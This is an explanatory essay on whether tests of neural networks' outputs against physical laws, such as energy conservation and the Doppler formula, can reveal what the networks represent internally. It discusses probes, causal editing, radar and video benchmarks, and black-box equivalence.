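# Whether tests against physical laws can reveal the internal representations behind a neural network's physical consistency

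## What it means for a network to obey, encode and use a physical law

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Scientists and engineers train networks on measurements or simulations of physical systems, such as fluids, pendulums or moving bodies, and then use them to predict what those systems will do, often because a network runs faster than a conventional simulation. Many of these networks predict well, but nobody wrote the laws of physics into them, and an accurate prediction does not show how the network produced it. Researchers have therefore begun to check predictions against known laws, for example by testing whether a predicted motion conserves energy, or whether a predicted radar echo shifts in frequency by the amount the target's speed requires. How much such checks reveal about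 the inside of the network is disputed.

### Layers, training and scores

A network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers x by a table of weights W, adds constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each result, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The layer's output, h = σ(Wx + b), is a list of numbers called its activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A frozen network is a trained network whose weights researchers don't change while they study it.

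Many of the networks at issue here are transformers, which split their input into positions, such as words in a sentence, patches of a video or moments in a recording. Attention heads move information between positions. To update a position, a head gives every position a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then takes a weighted average of information from across the input and adds the result to the activations at the position it is updating. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this routing as the main job of attention, while other layers transform the information at each position separately. The routing matters for physics because a network that receives only the locations of objects has to combine at least two moments to calculate speed.

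Training compares the network's output with the correct answer, measures the error (as the average absolute error, say), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, many thousands of times. Usually the error measure contains no term for any physical law. If the trained network obeys a physical law, it does so because obeying the law lowered the error on the training examples, and a rough imitation that works only on those examples might have lowered it just as much.

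Two scores recur in what follows. The first, R², compares a set of predictions ŷ with true values y whose mean is ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the mean every time, and negative for anything worse than that. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. If the true speeds are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres per second and a network predicts exactly half of each, the correlation is 1 but R² is about −0.38.

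### Four claims about a swing

Take a child's swing, with friction ignored. A network receives the swing's angle θ and its angular speed ω, and predicts both a tenth of a second later. The relevant law is the conservation of energy. For each kilogram on a swing with ropes of length L, the energy is

E = ½L²ω² + gL(1 − cos θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the energy of motion and the second the energy of height, and their sum stays constant as the swing moves. Someone who says that the network "has learned" this law could mean any of four things.

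- Obeying: over a stated range of swings, the predicted angle and speed have the same energy as the angle and speed that went in. This is physical consistency, and an output test, one that uses only inputs and outputs, can check it.
- Encoding: some simple formula recovers the energy from the activations of an internal layer.
- Using: the prediction depends on the activations that carry the energy, so that changing them changes the predicted motion.
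- Mirroring: the steps inside the network correspond to the steps of the law. One part computes the energy of motion, another the energy of height, a third adds them, and the later steps hold the total fixed.

The first of these needs the words "over a stated range" because a rule may be accurate only within limits. The schoolbook rule that a pendulum takes the same time to swing through any arc is accurate to about one per cent up to 23 degrees either side of the vertical. That range is the rule's domain of validity if an error of one per cent is acceptable. A network that still followed the rule at 60 degrees would be wrong by about seven per cent.

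A network can obey a physical law without encoding it if the network works like a lookup table. Such a network could divide all possible starting states into small cells, each with one internal unit that switches on only for that cell, and store the right answer in the weights leading out of the unit. With small enough cells, the predictions conserve energy to any desired precision. But a linear formula for energy fitted to the activations from half of the cells fails on the other half, because those cells activate different units. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes the same point with tic-tac-toe: a program could predict every board position from a stored list of move sequences, and it would be unhelpful to say that it had a model of the game.

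Trained networks may sometimes not encode the quantity either. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained one network to predict the next state of a simulated wave and another to predict a target tied to the wave's energy. A linear formula recovered the energy from the first network with an R² of only 0.13, and from the second with 0.99. The evidence is weak because the paper's summary table lists only the 0.99 figure for the wave, and because the first network's activations could still encode the energy nonlinearly.

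Liao and Cao's evidence for encoding without using is much better, and it comes from a pendulum. The network received the pendulum's full state and predicted the next one. A linear formula recovered the energy from its activations with an R² of 1.00. Liao and Cao then overwrote the part of the activations that the formula relied on with the value from a state with a different energy, and let the network finish its prediction. The change in energy had almost no correlation with the change in the output (−0.01), and the edit had about 0.3 times the effect of a similar edit in a random direction. This result makes sense because the present angle and speed already determine the next ones, so the energy adds nothing. The activations could hold several copies of the energy, in which case overwriting one would leave the network able to use the rest. Liao and Cao accept that this can weaken their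 test, but they report the same null result when they overwrote up to sixteen directions at once.

A network can encode a quantity without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example, a network that adds three numbers i, j and k. Its three internal units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output gives the second unit a weight of one and the other two a weight of zero, so the partial sum i + j is perfectly encoded in a unit that has no effect on the answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) also found, using synthetic tests, that properties a task did not need could still be recovered from language networks with high accuracy.

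A network can use a physical quantity without mirroring the law that involves it. For example, the swing network might compute the energy, use it to classify the swing as small, medium or large, and then look up the motion in a separate table for each class. Overwriting the energy would change the prediction, so the network uses it. But no part of the network adds an energy of motion to an energy of height or holds a total constant, and the network would probably predict incorrectly for a swing larger than any in its tables.

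Each of the four claims needs its own evidence, because a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a network could reproduce the law step for step but with a wrong value of g, and its outputs would then break the true law everywhere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts claims about internal features into six levels, from "statistically encoded" up to an account that predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. It likewise describes these levels as kinds of evidential commitment rather than a universal chain of implications.

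### Probes and their controls

The claim of encoding depends on what counts as "some simple formula". The energy of the swing is a function of its angle and speed, so any layer that still determines the angle and speed also determines the energy, and some formula, perhaps a very complicated one, would extract it. A later layer cannot contain information about the input that an earlier one lacked. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file as raw code. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would help a person in time to run. Encoding is therefore a matter of usable information, which is the information that a limited kind of readout can extract. Baker and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Use and usability*, find the same division across philosophy, neuroscience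 and computer science, where "representation" may mean information that is merely present, in a usable format, or actually used by later processing.

The usual limited readout is a linear probe, ŷ = w·h + b. Researchers fit the coefficients w and b to predict a physical quantity y from the activations h of a frozen network. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they measure it without influencing it. A high score means little without controls, and three are standard.

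- A probe on the raw input. If a linear formula recovers the quantity directly from what the network receives, finding it in the activations says nothing about the network's own work. The swing's angular speed would fail this control at once, because it is one of the two inputs.
- A probe on an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. Random layers can make a quantity easier to read: in Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, they alone cut a probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent.
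- A probe trained on random labels, which shows how much the probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in a vocabulary an arbitrary part of speech and trained probes to reproduce it. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 on the arbitrary ones. A probe that was itself a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its success on the real task said little about the activations.

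For physical quantities, the random-label control shuffles the true values among the examples. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* when they probed video-generating networks for quantities such as speed and gravity, and the average R² fell to −0.056, about what chance would give. Barez and colleagues list concluding that a quantity is absent because a probe failed among the misuses of probes, since the probe may be too weak to extract it.

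### A formal definition of a world model

Li and colleagues build on probing to define what it takes for a network to contain a "world model", a phrase that researchers had used in several incompatible senses. Their definition has four ingredients. There is a world W, and an observation function α that turns the state of the world into the network's input X. The network f maps X to an output Y, and it does so in two stages: f₁ runs from the input to the activations Z of some internal layer, and f₂ from those activations to the output. Finally there is the candidate model M, a simplified description of the world. The activations contain the world model M if there are two functions, φ₁ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

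φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, describing the world directly gives the same result as observing it, running the network as far as the internal layer, and reading the description off the activations. Both φ₁ and g must belong to classes of simple functions fixed in advance, because otherwise almost any network would qualify. A linear g is called a linear probe. For the swing, M could be the energy, φ₁ the formula for E, and g the probe.

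Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers M from the input X, which formalizes the raw-input control. It is "emergent" only if no equally simple function recovers M from the output Y. This condition is needed because a network trained to report the energy must contain it. If the simple functions are the linear ones, the swing's energy meets both conditions, since it depends on the square of the speed and the cosine of the angle. Li and colleagues add that in practice the equations need only hold approximately, and that a model may be "local", meaning valid for a subset of the states of the world.

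So far the definition covers encoding. Using enters with the causal condition. Let A be some aspect of the output and h the function that extracts it from Y. The world model is causal if there is a function φ₂ from M to A such that

h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

provided that the aspect in question varies from input to input. The value of the model then fixes that aspect of the output, and someone who edits the activations so that g returns a different value should see the output change as φ₂ prescribes. Li and colleagues' example is a network, described by Radford and colleagues in 2017, that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers held that unit at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they held it at one, positive text.

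The swing shows why the editing is essential. Let A be the energy of the predicted motion. If the network obeys the conservation of energy and also encodes the energy, then on every ordinary input the predicted energy equals the encoded energy, and the causal equation holds whether or not the predicted energy depends on the encoded one. The two cases can be told apart only with activations that no ordinary input would produce, so Li and colleagues recommend testing the equation on such activations. By this standard, the energy in Liao and Cao's pendulum network is a world model, but the edits gave no sign that it is a causal one.

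Researchers make such edits in two main ways. Activation patching replaces some of the activations from one input with those from another and measures how the output changes. Steering adds to or edits the activations to change the physical quantity that researchers take them to represent.

Even a causal world model falls short of mirroring a physical law, because Li and colleagues deliberately define it by the state of the world and not by how that state changes. The theory of causal abstraction covers the fuller claim. It treats a network as carrying out an algorithm when interventions on the algorithm's steps have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network's activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that trained networks often fit a high-level algorithm only after a translation, such as a rotation of the coordinates used to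 describe the activations. The energy of a swing, for example, might be spread over hundreds of units and appear as a single number only after the right rotation.

### The gap that output tests leave

Most checks of learned physics test only whether a network's outputs obey a law. In *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* (2026), Chen, Parker and Arora tested networks that predict radar signals from recorded body motion, and found that some of them agreed closely with the law linking a target's speed to the frequency of its echo. They wrote that their scores work only at the output level and "do not reveal the internal mechanisms responsible for physical consistency". A low score reliably exposes a failure, but different internal computations can produce the same high-scoring outputs. In *LAWFUL* (2026), they examined the internal workings of one of the networks and distinguished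 three claims: that a network has learned a law, that its internal computation uses what it has learned, and that this holds throughout the law's domain of validity. It remains unclear how far agreement at the output can count as evidence for any of the three.

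## Output tests: comparing predictions with a known law

An output test needs a law that fixes the right answer. The radar networks of Chen, Parker and Arora are a convenient first case, because the law that applies to them is one short formula. A Doppler radar sends out a radio wave and receives the echo. When the target moves towards the radar or away from it, the echo comes back at a slightly different frequency, and the shift is

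f = 2v/λ

where v is the radial velocity, meaning the target's velocity along the line that joins it to the radar, and λ is the wavelength. The 2 is there because the movement changes the length of the wave's path twice, on the way out and on the way back. At 5.8 GHz the wavelength is about 5.2 cm, so a target moving at 1 metre per second shifts the echo by about 39 Hz, and one moving at half that speed shifts it by about 19 Hz. Movement across the line of sight causes no shift.

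A walking person produces many Doppler shifts at once, because the torso, arms and legs move at different speeds. A spectrogram shows how much echo power arrives at each frequency over time. In *MoCap2Radar*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2025) trained a transformer to predict the spectrogram from motion capture, a recording of the positions of reflective markers on the body. The training examples contained positions and measured spectrograms but no velocities and no Doppler formula. The network was not given the radar's position either, so it had to learn this during training.

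In *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?*, Chen and colleagues tested whether networks that predict radar spectra from motion-capture data follow the Doppler law. One man wore 53 markers and walked around a laboratory seven metres square. For training he walked along the diagonals at several speeds, and for the test he walked freely, changing speed and direction. Each input is a one-second window of marker positions, and each output is the radar spectrum for that second at 256 frequencies. A new window starts every eighth of a second, which gives 5,757 windows for training and 2,416 for the test, or about twelve minutes and five minutes of walking.

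### Three scores for the Doppler law

The first score, frequency-velocity alignment (FVA), tests whether the predicted frequencies rise and fall when they should. Chen and colleagues calculate each marker's radial velocity from its recorded positions and convert it to a frequency with the Doppler formula. They then average over the markers, giving more weight to larger parts of the body, because these reflect more of the wave. This average is the reference. From the network's predicted spectrum they take the centroid, which is the average frequency weighted by power. FVA is the correlation between the two over the whole test:

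FVA = corr(f_pred, f_ref)

The second, the Doppler consistency score (DCS), uses a designed perturbation. Multiplying every marker's radial velocity by a factor α should multiply every Doppler frequency by the same α. Chen and colleagues scaled the motion by ten factors from 0.1 to 1.0 and measured how much the predicted centroids shrank. If f₁ is the centroid predicted for the original motion and f_α the one predicted for the scaled motion, the network's own factor is

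α_pred = Σ f₁ f_α / Σ f₁²

with the sums running over all windows. DCS then has the same form as R²:

DCS = 1 − Σ(α − α_pred)² / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the mean of the ten factors. A network that scales perfectly scores 1. A network that makes the same prediction however slow the motion has an α_pred of 1 every time, and its DCS works out at −2.45.

The third score reverses the motion, so that α is −1 and every predicted frequency should change sign. For each window, a product s is +1 if the sign changed and −1 if it stayed the same, and

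sign score = ½(1 + mean of s)

A perfect network scores 1, and one that picks signs at random scores 0.5.

None of the three measures checks the constant in the law. A network that halved every correct frequency would still have an FVA of 1. Its DCS would also be 1, because DCS compares the network only with itself. The mistake would have to show up in the ordinary reconstruction error, which measures the distance from the real radar recording.

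### Similar errors, very different physics

Chen and colleagues compared six networks, training each one six times from different random starting weights. ST (Flat) has one layer of spatial attention, which combines the markers at each instant, and one layer of temporal attention, which combines the instants. HST (Full) groups the markers by body part first. Three variants of HST replace the spatial attention, the temporal attention or both with plain averages. The last network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer, which receives the whole second of data as a single list of numbers. The table gives averages over the six runs.

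| Network | Reconstruction error (dB) | FVA | DCS | Sign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST (Flat) | 4.760 | 0.945 | 0.969 | 0.695 |
| HST (Full) | 4.823 | 0.928 | 0.918 | 0.677 |
| HST without spatial attention | 4.725 | 0.944 | 0.974 | 0.697 |
| HST without temporal attention | 4.947 | 0.302 | −1.116 | 0.051 |
| HST without any attention | 4.997 | 0.279 | −0.091 | 0.062 |
| MLP | 8.034 | 0.010 | 0.654 | 0.305 |

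The five transformer variants differ by less than 0.3 dB, or about 6 per cent, in reconstruction error, but those with temporal attention reach an FVA of about 0.94 and those without it reach about 0.30. This is probably because the reconstruction error counts all 256 frequencies equally, including the many where a walking man returns almost no signal, while the centroid depends mostly on the few strong ones. A frequency 10 dB stronger carries ten times the weight in the centroid. A network can therefore get most of the spectrum right and still put the main echo in the wrong place.

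The DCS values for the networks without temporal attention are less reliable than their FVA values. The network without any attention has an average DCS of −0.091, but the standard deviation over its six runs is 1.1, so the average does not describe a typical run. The network lacking only temporal attention has an average of −1.116, which is between a perfect response and no response to the slower motion, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

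The two networks without temporal attention have sign scores of 0.05 and 0.06. Chen and colleagues describe this as chance level, but chance is 0.5 by their own formula. A score of 0.05 means that the sign stayed the same in about 95 per cent of the windows, whereas guessing would change it in about half. The FVA that Chen and colleagues computed for the reversed motion also suggests that the predictions barely changed. If a prediction does not change when the motion reverses, its correlation with the reversed reference is exactly minus its ordinary FVA. FVA went from 0.302 to −0.268 for the network without temporal attention, and from 0.279 to −0.284 for the one without any attention.

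A likely explanation is that these networks infer the direction of movement from the direction the body faces. People nearly always walk forwards, so this shortcut works in training and ordinary test data would not expose it. In *LAWFUL*, Chen and colleagues describe how to build such an altered input by keeping the markers' starting positions and multiplying the component of each later step along the line to the radar by a chosen factor. With a factor of −1, a man who was walking towards the radar drifts backwards while still facing it, and a network that relied on his posture would still predict that he is approaching.

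The better networks do not fully pass this test either. A sign score of about 0.70 means the predicted frequency failed to change sign in about three windows out of ten. The man may have hardly moved in some of these windows, because the score counts a tiny frequency with the wrong sign as heavily as a large one. But FVA also fell for the reversed motion, from about 0.94 to between 0.63 and 0.67. The Doppler law holds equally well in both directions, so the networks' predictions agree with it over only part of the range it covers.

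### What removing attention shows about the inside

The comparison between variants is the closest that the radar study comes to evidence about internal computation. Whether it suggests that HST (Full) computes velocity in its temporal attention depends on how the variants were made, and the paper is ambiguous about this. It describes them as keeping "all learned parameters" unchanged, which suggests that Chen and colleagues switched off parts of a trained network. But it also describes all models as trained under the same procedure, which suggests that each variant learned from scratch without those parts.

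The scores suggest that the variants were each trained from scratch. Switching off a component that a trained network relies on usually does a lot of damage, but the reconstruction error rose by less than 0.2 dB, and without spatial attention it fell. If so, the comparison shows which designs can learn to follow the Doppler law from these data, but not how the full network uses its temporal attention or whether any activation represents velocity.

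The result is still useful, and it makes sense because plain averaging over time discards the order of the instants unless each one carries a time label. But this kind of evidence can change with the design. In the original *MoCap2Radar* experiments, Chen and colleagues found that removing the spatial part made the predictions worse, and took this as a sign that the network had learned something about the shape of the body. In the later study, the variant without spatial attention had the lowest reconstruction error of all.

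### Passes that mean little

The MLP has an FVA of 0.010, so its predicted frequencies are essentially unrelated to the man's actual speed. But its DCS is 0.654, far above the scores of the transformers without temporal attention. Chen and colleagues suggest that the MLP behaves almost like a linear function. A linear function F of the displacement d satisfies F(αd) = αF(d) whatever its coefficients are, so even random coefficients would give a perfect DCS. The DCS measures proportionality, which holds for the Doppler law but also for many wrong formulas.

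Near-linearity cannot be the full explanation, though. A response proportional to α would change sign in every window when the motion reverses, but the MLP's sign score of 0.305 means it kept the old sign in about 70 per cent of them. Chen and colleagues regard this score as consistent with their explanation, but it fits only if the MLP is roughly linear for slowed motion but not for reversed motion. The MLP's failure is immediately clear from FVA, which is a good argument for never reporting DCS alone.

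Conservation laws are even easier to satisfy trivially. If a network predicts that the swing's next angle and speed will be the same as its present ones, its predictions conserve energy exactly at any horizon, but the predicted swing never moves. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a set of tests for weather-forecasting networks, includes a measure of total energy for which a drift close to zero counts as consistent. A forecast that repeated today's weather forever would have no drift. The same problem arises when researchers train a network to find a conserved quantity, since a function that returns the same number for every input is perfectly conserved. To address this, *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) adds a penalty to the training error when the learned quantity does not vary between trajectories.

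Repeating the present also scores well on ordinary accuracy. Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, measured how well for "world models" in the looser sense of the phrase, meaning networks that predict the next observation of an environment. If consecutive observations have a correlation ρ, and their statistics do not drift over time, copying the last one gives

R² = 2ρ − 1

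so a correlation of 0.99 yields an R² of 0.98 with no knowledge of how anything moves. Across four released models and several environments and ways of scoring, copying passed an R² of 0.5 in 28 of 38 cases. The trained models usually did better than that. But one of them predicted the position signal of a simulated agent with an R² of 0.956, which looks excellent until one learns that copying scored 0.979. Of 14 recent papers that reported how well such models predict, 11 gave no simple baseline of any kind.

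Surazhsky and colleagues recommend reporting 1 − A/B, where A is the model's squared error and B is the squared error of copying. This score is 0 when the two errors are equal and negative when the model's error is larger. A conservation test could apply a similar idea by scoring the predicted state's energy only if that state has moved roughly as far as the real one.

### Possible and impossible videos

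Many physical regularities have no convenient formula, such as the fact that objects do not vanish behind a screen or pass through each other. Researchers can test whether a network's predictions respect these regularities without an equation for the objects' exact motion. The usual method comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that should be impossible. Researchers show a network two closely matched videos, one possible and one impossible, and record its prediction error, which they call "surprise". The network passes if the error is larger for the impossible video.

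In 2022, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues published an influential output test in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*. They tested a network called PLATO on videos of physically possible and impossible events. PLATO received each frame already divided into objects and represented every object by its own short list of numbers. For comparison, they trained "flat" networks, which used one list for the whole scene. The researchers made the impossible videos by joining the beginning of one possible video to the end of another. In one impossible video, a falling plank lands flat on the ground although a cube lies beneath it. Every frame, and every pair of neighbouring frames, occurs equally often in the possible and the impossible videos.

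This pairing prevents a predictor from passing the test by copying the current frame. Such a predictor makes errors that depend only on pairs of neighbouring frames, so its total error is the same for both kinds of video. Piloto and colleagues ran one as a check. PLATO's surprise was higher for the impossible videos in 66 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the physical principle, where chance is 50. The flat network with equal capacity reached 71 per cent for continuity of motion and 69 per cent for the direction of a rebound, although the rebound figure varied so much between training runs that it was not significantly above chance. For the other three principles it stayed within about one point of 50. Dividing the scene into objects evidently helped, but this result, like the one for temporal attention in the radar networks, is evidence about a design and does not show what PLATO computes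 with its objects.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests a network that is not given ready-made objects. The network, V-JEPA, has an encoder that turns video into activations and a predictor that estimates the activations for parts of the video it has not received. Its surprise is the distance between the activations predicted for the coming frames and those the encoder computes once the frames arrive. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on one benchmark, IntPhys, and in 66 and 62 per cent on two others. A network that predicted pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks.

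The test sits at the edge of what counts as an output test. V-JEPA's prediction is its output, but the coordinates in which the error is measured are ones that the network learned for itself. If the encoder discards a property, a change in that property cannot raise the surprise. V-JEPA showed no significant gain over untrained networks when objects changed colour, which is what one would expect if the encoder kept little about colour, although the test cannot confirm that this is the reason. (Researchers have since probed the layers of a successor, V-JEPA 2, for physical quantities directly.)

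On videos about whether a platform supports an object, untrained networks chose correctly 58 per cent of the time, presumably because the pairs differed in some superficial way. V-JEPA scored 98 per cent, far above this baseline, so its result still holds. For collisions and for solid objects passing through each other, V-JEPA was not clearly better than an untrained network. For each principle, Garrido and colleagues used the number of past frames that gave the best score, so the figures show the network's best performance. They report that using a fixed number makes only a minor difference.

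The effect is also small in absolute terms. In the IntPhys videos about objects vanishing, the average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, while the standard deviation across videos was at least 0.012. Such a small difference is usable only because the videos in each pair are closely matched, and anything else that differs between them can affect the result. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) criticises existing tests for averaging surprise over large areas or long stretches of time, because the average does not show whether the network reacted to the violation or to something elsewhere in the scene. *IntPhys 2* (2025) examined the timing of surprise in a harder scene, in which a ball goes behind a screen and should come out again. When the ball should have reappeared, V-JEPA's surprise was no higher for the impossible video than for the possible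 one. Detecting the ball's absence would have required information from almost 200 frames earlier.

Some surprise tests use less carefully designed pairs than PLATO's. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduces a small network, LeWM, and reports that its surprise rises when an object suddenly jumps to a random place. The error of a predictor that repeats the last frame would also rise, because that frame shows the object in its old position, so a jump in full view tests very little physics.

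### Changing one physical property at a time

Surprise tests give a yes-or-no result. *MultiEcho* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) returned to DCS's approach of changing a physical quantity by a known amount and measuring the response, and applied it to networks that predict or encode video. Zhu and Zhang simulated nine physical systems, including springs, spreading heat and bouncing balls, and varied 24 properties such as stiffness and gravity while holding everything else in the scene fixed. They then fed the videos to seven frozen configurations of five released models.

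Their main contribution is to separate three things that a single score would mix up. One is whether the network's response to a change is regular enough to predict from a few examples. Another is whether the property can be recovered from the response. The last is whether the response is physically right, for which they use a relative error

e = ‖ΔZ − ΔT‖ / ‖ΔT‖

where ΔT is the change in the true next frame when the property changes, and ΔZ the change in the predicted one. For networks that predict activations, the true frame first goes through the same encoder. A perfect response gives 0. A network whose prediction does not change at all gives 1.

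LeWM does well on the first two. From three reference examples, a fitted formula predicted its complete response to a new value of the property with a median R² of 0.74, and another recovered the value itself with a median R² of 0.76. But its physical error was between 0.97 and 1.06 for spring stiffness, heat diffusion and the gravity acting on a bouncing ball, at every size of change. C-JEPA, which predicts the future of separate objects, scored between 1.03 and 1.12, so both were about as wrong as a network that ignored the change.

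Zhu and Zhang break the error down with an identity:

e² = (A − 1)² + 2A(1 − c)

A is the size of the predicted change relative to the true one, and c is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For the smallest change in heat diffusion, C-JEPA had an A of 0.25 and a c of 0.00, so its response was a quarter of the correct size and its direction was unrelated to the correct one. LeWM had an A of 0.47 and a c of 0.22. Both networks reacted to the physical change, but mostly in the wrong way, so a test that measured only whether they reacted would have passed them.

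LeWM had learned from videos of a simulated robot arm, and C-JEPA's encoder from videos of simple objects colliding. Heat and springs were out-of-distribution for both, so these failures show that whatever physics the networks had learned did not extend to them, but leave open whether the networks would also fail on robot arms and collisions.

Limited precision can also distort the results. Cosmos, a much larger model that generates images, had a very poor e of 5.8 for the smallest heat change, but that change was too small for the images to show properly. They store each colour value in only 8 bits, and even a perfect copy of the true frames would score 1.3 after rounding to 8 bits.

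One of the *MultiEcho* experiments was designed to separate geometry from physics. Zhu and Zhang simulated soft materials with different internal damping, then reset the simulation so that the positions and velocities matched exactly while the damping still differed. The materials move differently after the reset, but only the earlier frames show which is which. C-JEPA and a version of V-JEPA 2 both met Zhu and Zhang's preset criterion for following the visible compression, but the criterion was lenient, and their R² values were 0.125 and 0.031. For the part of the future that depended on the material, they scored −0.07 and 0.34, compared with 0.82 for a benchmark that used the visible history. These scores come from a fixed linear readout, so part of the shortfall could come from the readout rather than the networks.

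### What a failure and a pass leave open

Chen and colleagues call their radar scores "necessary but not sufficient", which is true of all these tests. A failure is evidence that the network doesn't follow the law over the range of inputs tested, provided that the reference is right. The radar reference is only approximate, because it uses the surface area of each body part to estimate how strongly that part reflects, and it reduces a whole spectrum to one average. Errors in the reference may well explain an FVA of 0.945 instead of 1, but they can't explain an FVA of 0.30, because other networks reached 0.94 against the same reference.

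Passing an output test rules out only some explanations of how a network makes its predictions. With FVA alone, ST (Flat) might have been estimating the man's speed from how quickly he took his steps. The scaling test makes this unlikely, because it shrinks the movements without changing their timing, and the predicted frequencies shrank as they should. But the network could still be computing a velocity for every marker and combining them, as the reference does, or using mainly the torso's velocity, which would give nearly the same average. It could also be interpolating between walking patterns stored in its weights, as a fine enough lookup table would. An input in which only one arm speeds up would distinguish some of these possibilities, but Chen and colleagues always scaled the whole body at once. To find out which parts of ST (Flat) were responsible, they later examined its activations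 and found that a circuit of half its components accounts for most of the Doppler consistency.

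## Theory: what outputs can and cannot settle about internals

Several explanations are consistent with the radar scores, and a better-chosen output test might rule out some of them. An output test can distinguish two explanations if they imply different outputs for some input, but not if they imply the same output for every input. A small example contains both cases.

### Three programs and a thrown ball

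Someone throws a ball straight up, and a camera records its height every tenth of a second. The first three heights are 0, 0.95 and 1.80 metres. Three programs each predict the next height, ignoring air resistance and rounding g to 10 m/s².

Program A fits a parabola of the form x = x₀ + v₀t − 5t² to the whole history. The value of g is built in, so the program chooses only the starting height x₀ and the starting speed v₀, to minimize the sum of the squared errors. Here the curve with x₀ = 0 and v₀ = 10 passes through all three points, and at 0.3 seconds it reaches 3 − 0.45 = 2.55 metres.

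Program B computes a velocity from the last two heights, (1.80 − 0.95)/0.1 = 8.5 metres per second, and stores it. It then subtracts the 1 metre per second that gravity removes in a tenth of a second and moves the ball at the remaining 7.5 metres per second, to a height of 1.80 + 0.75 = 2.55 metres.

Program C stores no velocity. It uses the formula

x(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1) − gΔt²

where t counts the recordings and Δt is the time between them. That gives 3.60 − 0.95 − 0.10 = 2.55 metres.

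The programs agree whenever the three heights come from a real throw and the camera is exact, because A's curve then passes through all three heights. A tester who used only real throws could not tell A from the others, however many throws they ran.

We can distinguish A from B and C by giving them a history that no thrown ball could have. If we change only the first height, to 0.3 metres, no curve of the right form passes through all three points. A then fits the closest curve it can, which misses the points by 5, 10 and 5 centimetres, and predicts 2.35 metres. B and C ignore the first height and still predict 2.55. The law doesn't determine a right answer for this input, so the test can't show which program is more accurate, but it does show that A works differently. Measurement errors also separate A from B and C, but by less. If each height has a random error of about 1 centimetre, A's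 prediction will typically be off by about 1.5 centimetres, and B's and C's by about 2.2, because A averages over more data. Trained networks can differ in the same way. Transformers trained on planetary orbits can learn either a Kepler-like solution, which fits a curve to the history, or a Newton-like one, which works from the forces.

B and C are a different matter. Writing out B's steps gives

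x(t+1) = x(t) + [(x(t) − x(t−1))/Δt − gΔt]Δt

which simplifies to C's formula. The two programs agree for every possible input, including impossible throws, apart from tiny rounding differences on an actual computer. No output test separates them.

A linear probe doesn't help much either. The velocity that B stores is a linear function of the last two heights, so a probe can recover it perfectly from the raw input of all three programs and from any internal layer that still holds those heights. The raw-input control is meant to detect this problem.

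Editing an internal value is a better test. Suppose the tester lets B compute its velocity of 8.5 metres per second and then overwrites it with 6.0. B now predicts 2.30 metres, although both heights are unchanged, so B evidently uses the stored velocity. C has no stored velocity to overwrite. But the tester has to know what else an edit changes. If he changes C's copy of the previous height from 0.95 to 1.20, a probe for velocity also reads 6.0, and C also predicts 2.30. Someone who saw only the probe's reading and the new prediction might well conclude that C stores a velocity. Access to the inside of a network therefore doesn't guarantee a single correct description of it, and the same difficulty arises in attempts at full reverse engineering.

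### Black-box equivalence

Edward Moore studied the general problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* in 1956. He considered a machine with a finite number of internal states. Each input determines the machine's next state, and each state has an output. An experimenter may choose the inputs and watch the outputs but may not look inside the machine. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Two machines are equivalent if every state of each has an equivalent state in the other.

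Experiments can at best narrow a machine down to the set of machines that behave the same way. One machine in that set has the fewest states, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. It completely describes the behaviour, but the machine being tested may have many more states and be built quite differently.

Even identifying a machine up to equivalence requires some prior knowledge of its internals. If the experimenter knows that the machine has at most n states, n − 1 inputs are enough to tell apart any two non-equivalent states. If every state is also reachable from every other, a long enough experiment can identify the machine. Moore proved that without such a limit no finite experiment is enough, because some other machine with different behaviour would have given the same results. A combination lock, for example, stays shut for every sequence except one, so a tester who hasn't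 tried that sequence can't distinguish it from a lock that never opens.

Outputs can still show that a program's internal states differ, because two histories that lead to different future outputs must leave it in different states. Suppose the ball's heights arrive one at a time, so the program has to remember what it needs. The right prediction is 2.55 metres after heights of 0.95 and 1.80 metres, and 2.30 metres after 1.20 and 1.80 metres. A program that gets both right must be in different states after the two histories, even though the latest height is the same. Its memory has to distinguish fast balls from slow ones, whether it stores a velocity, as B does, or the previous height, as C does.

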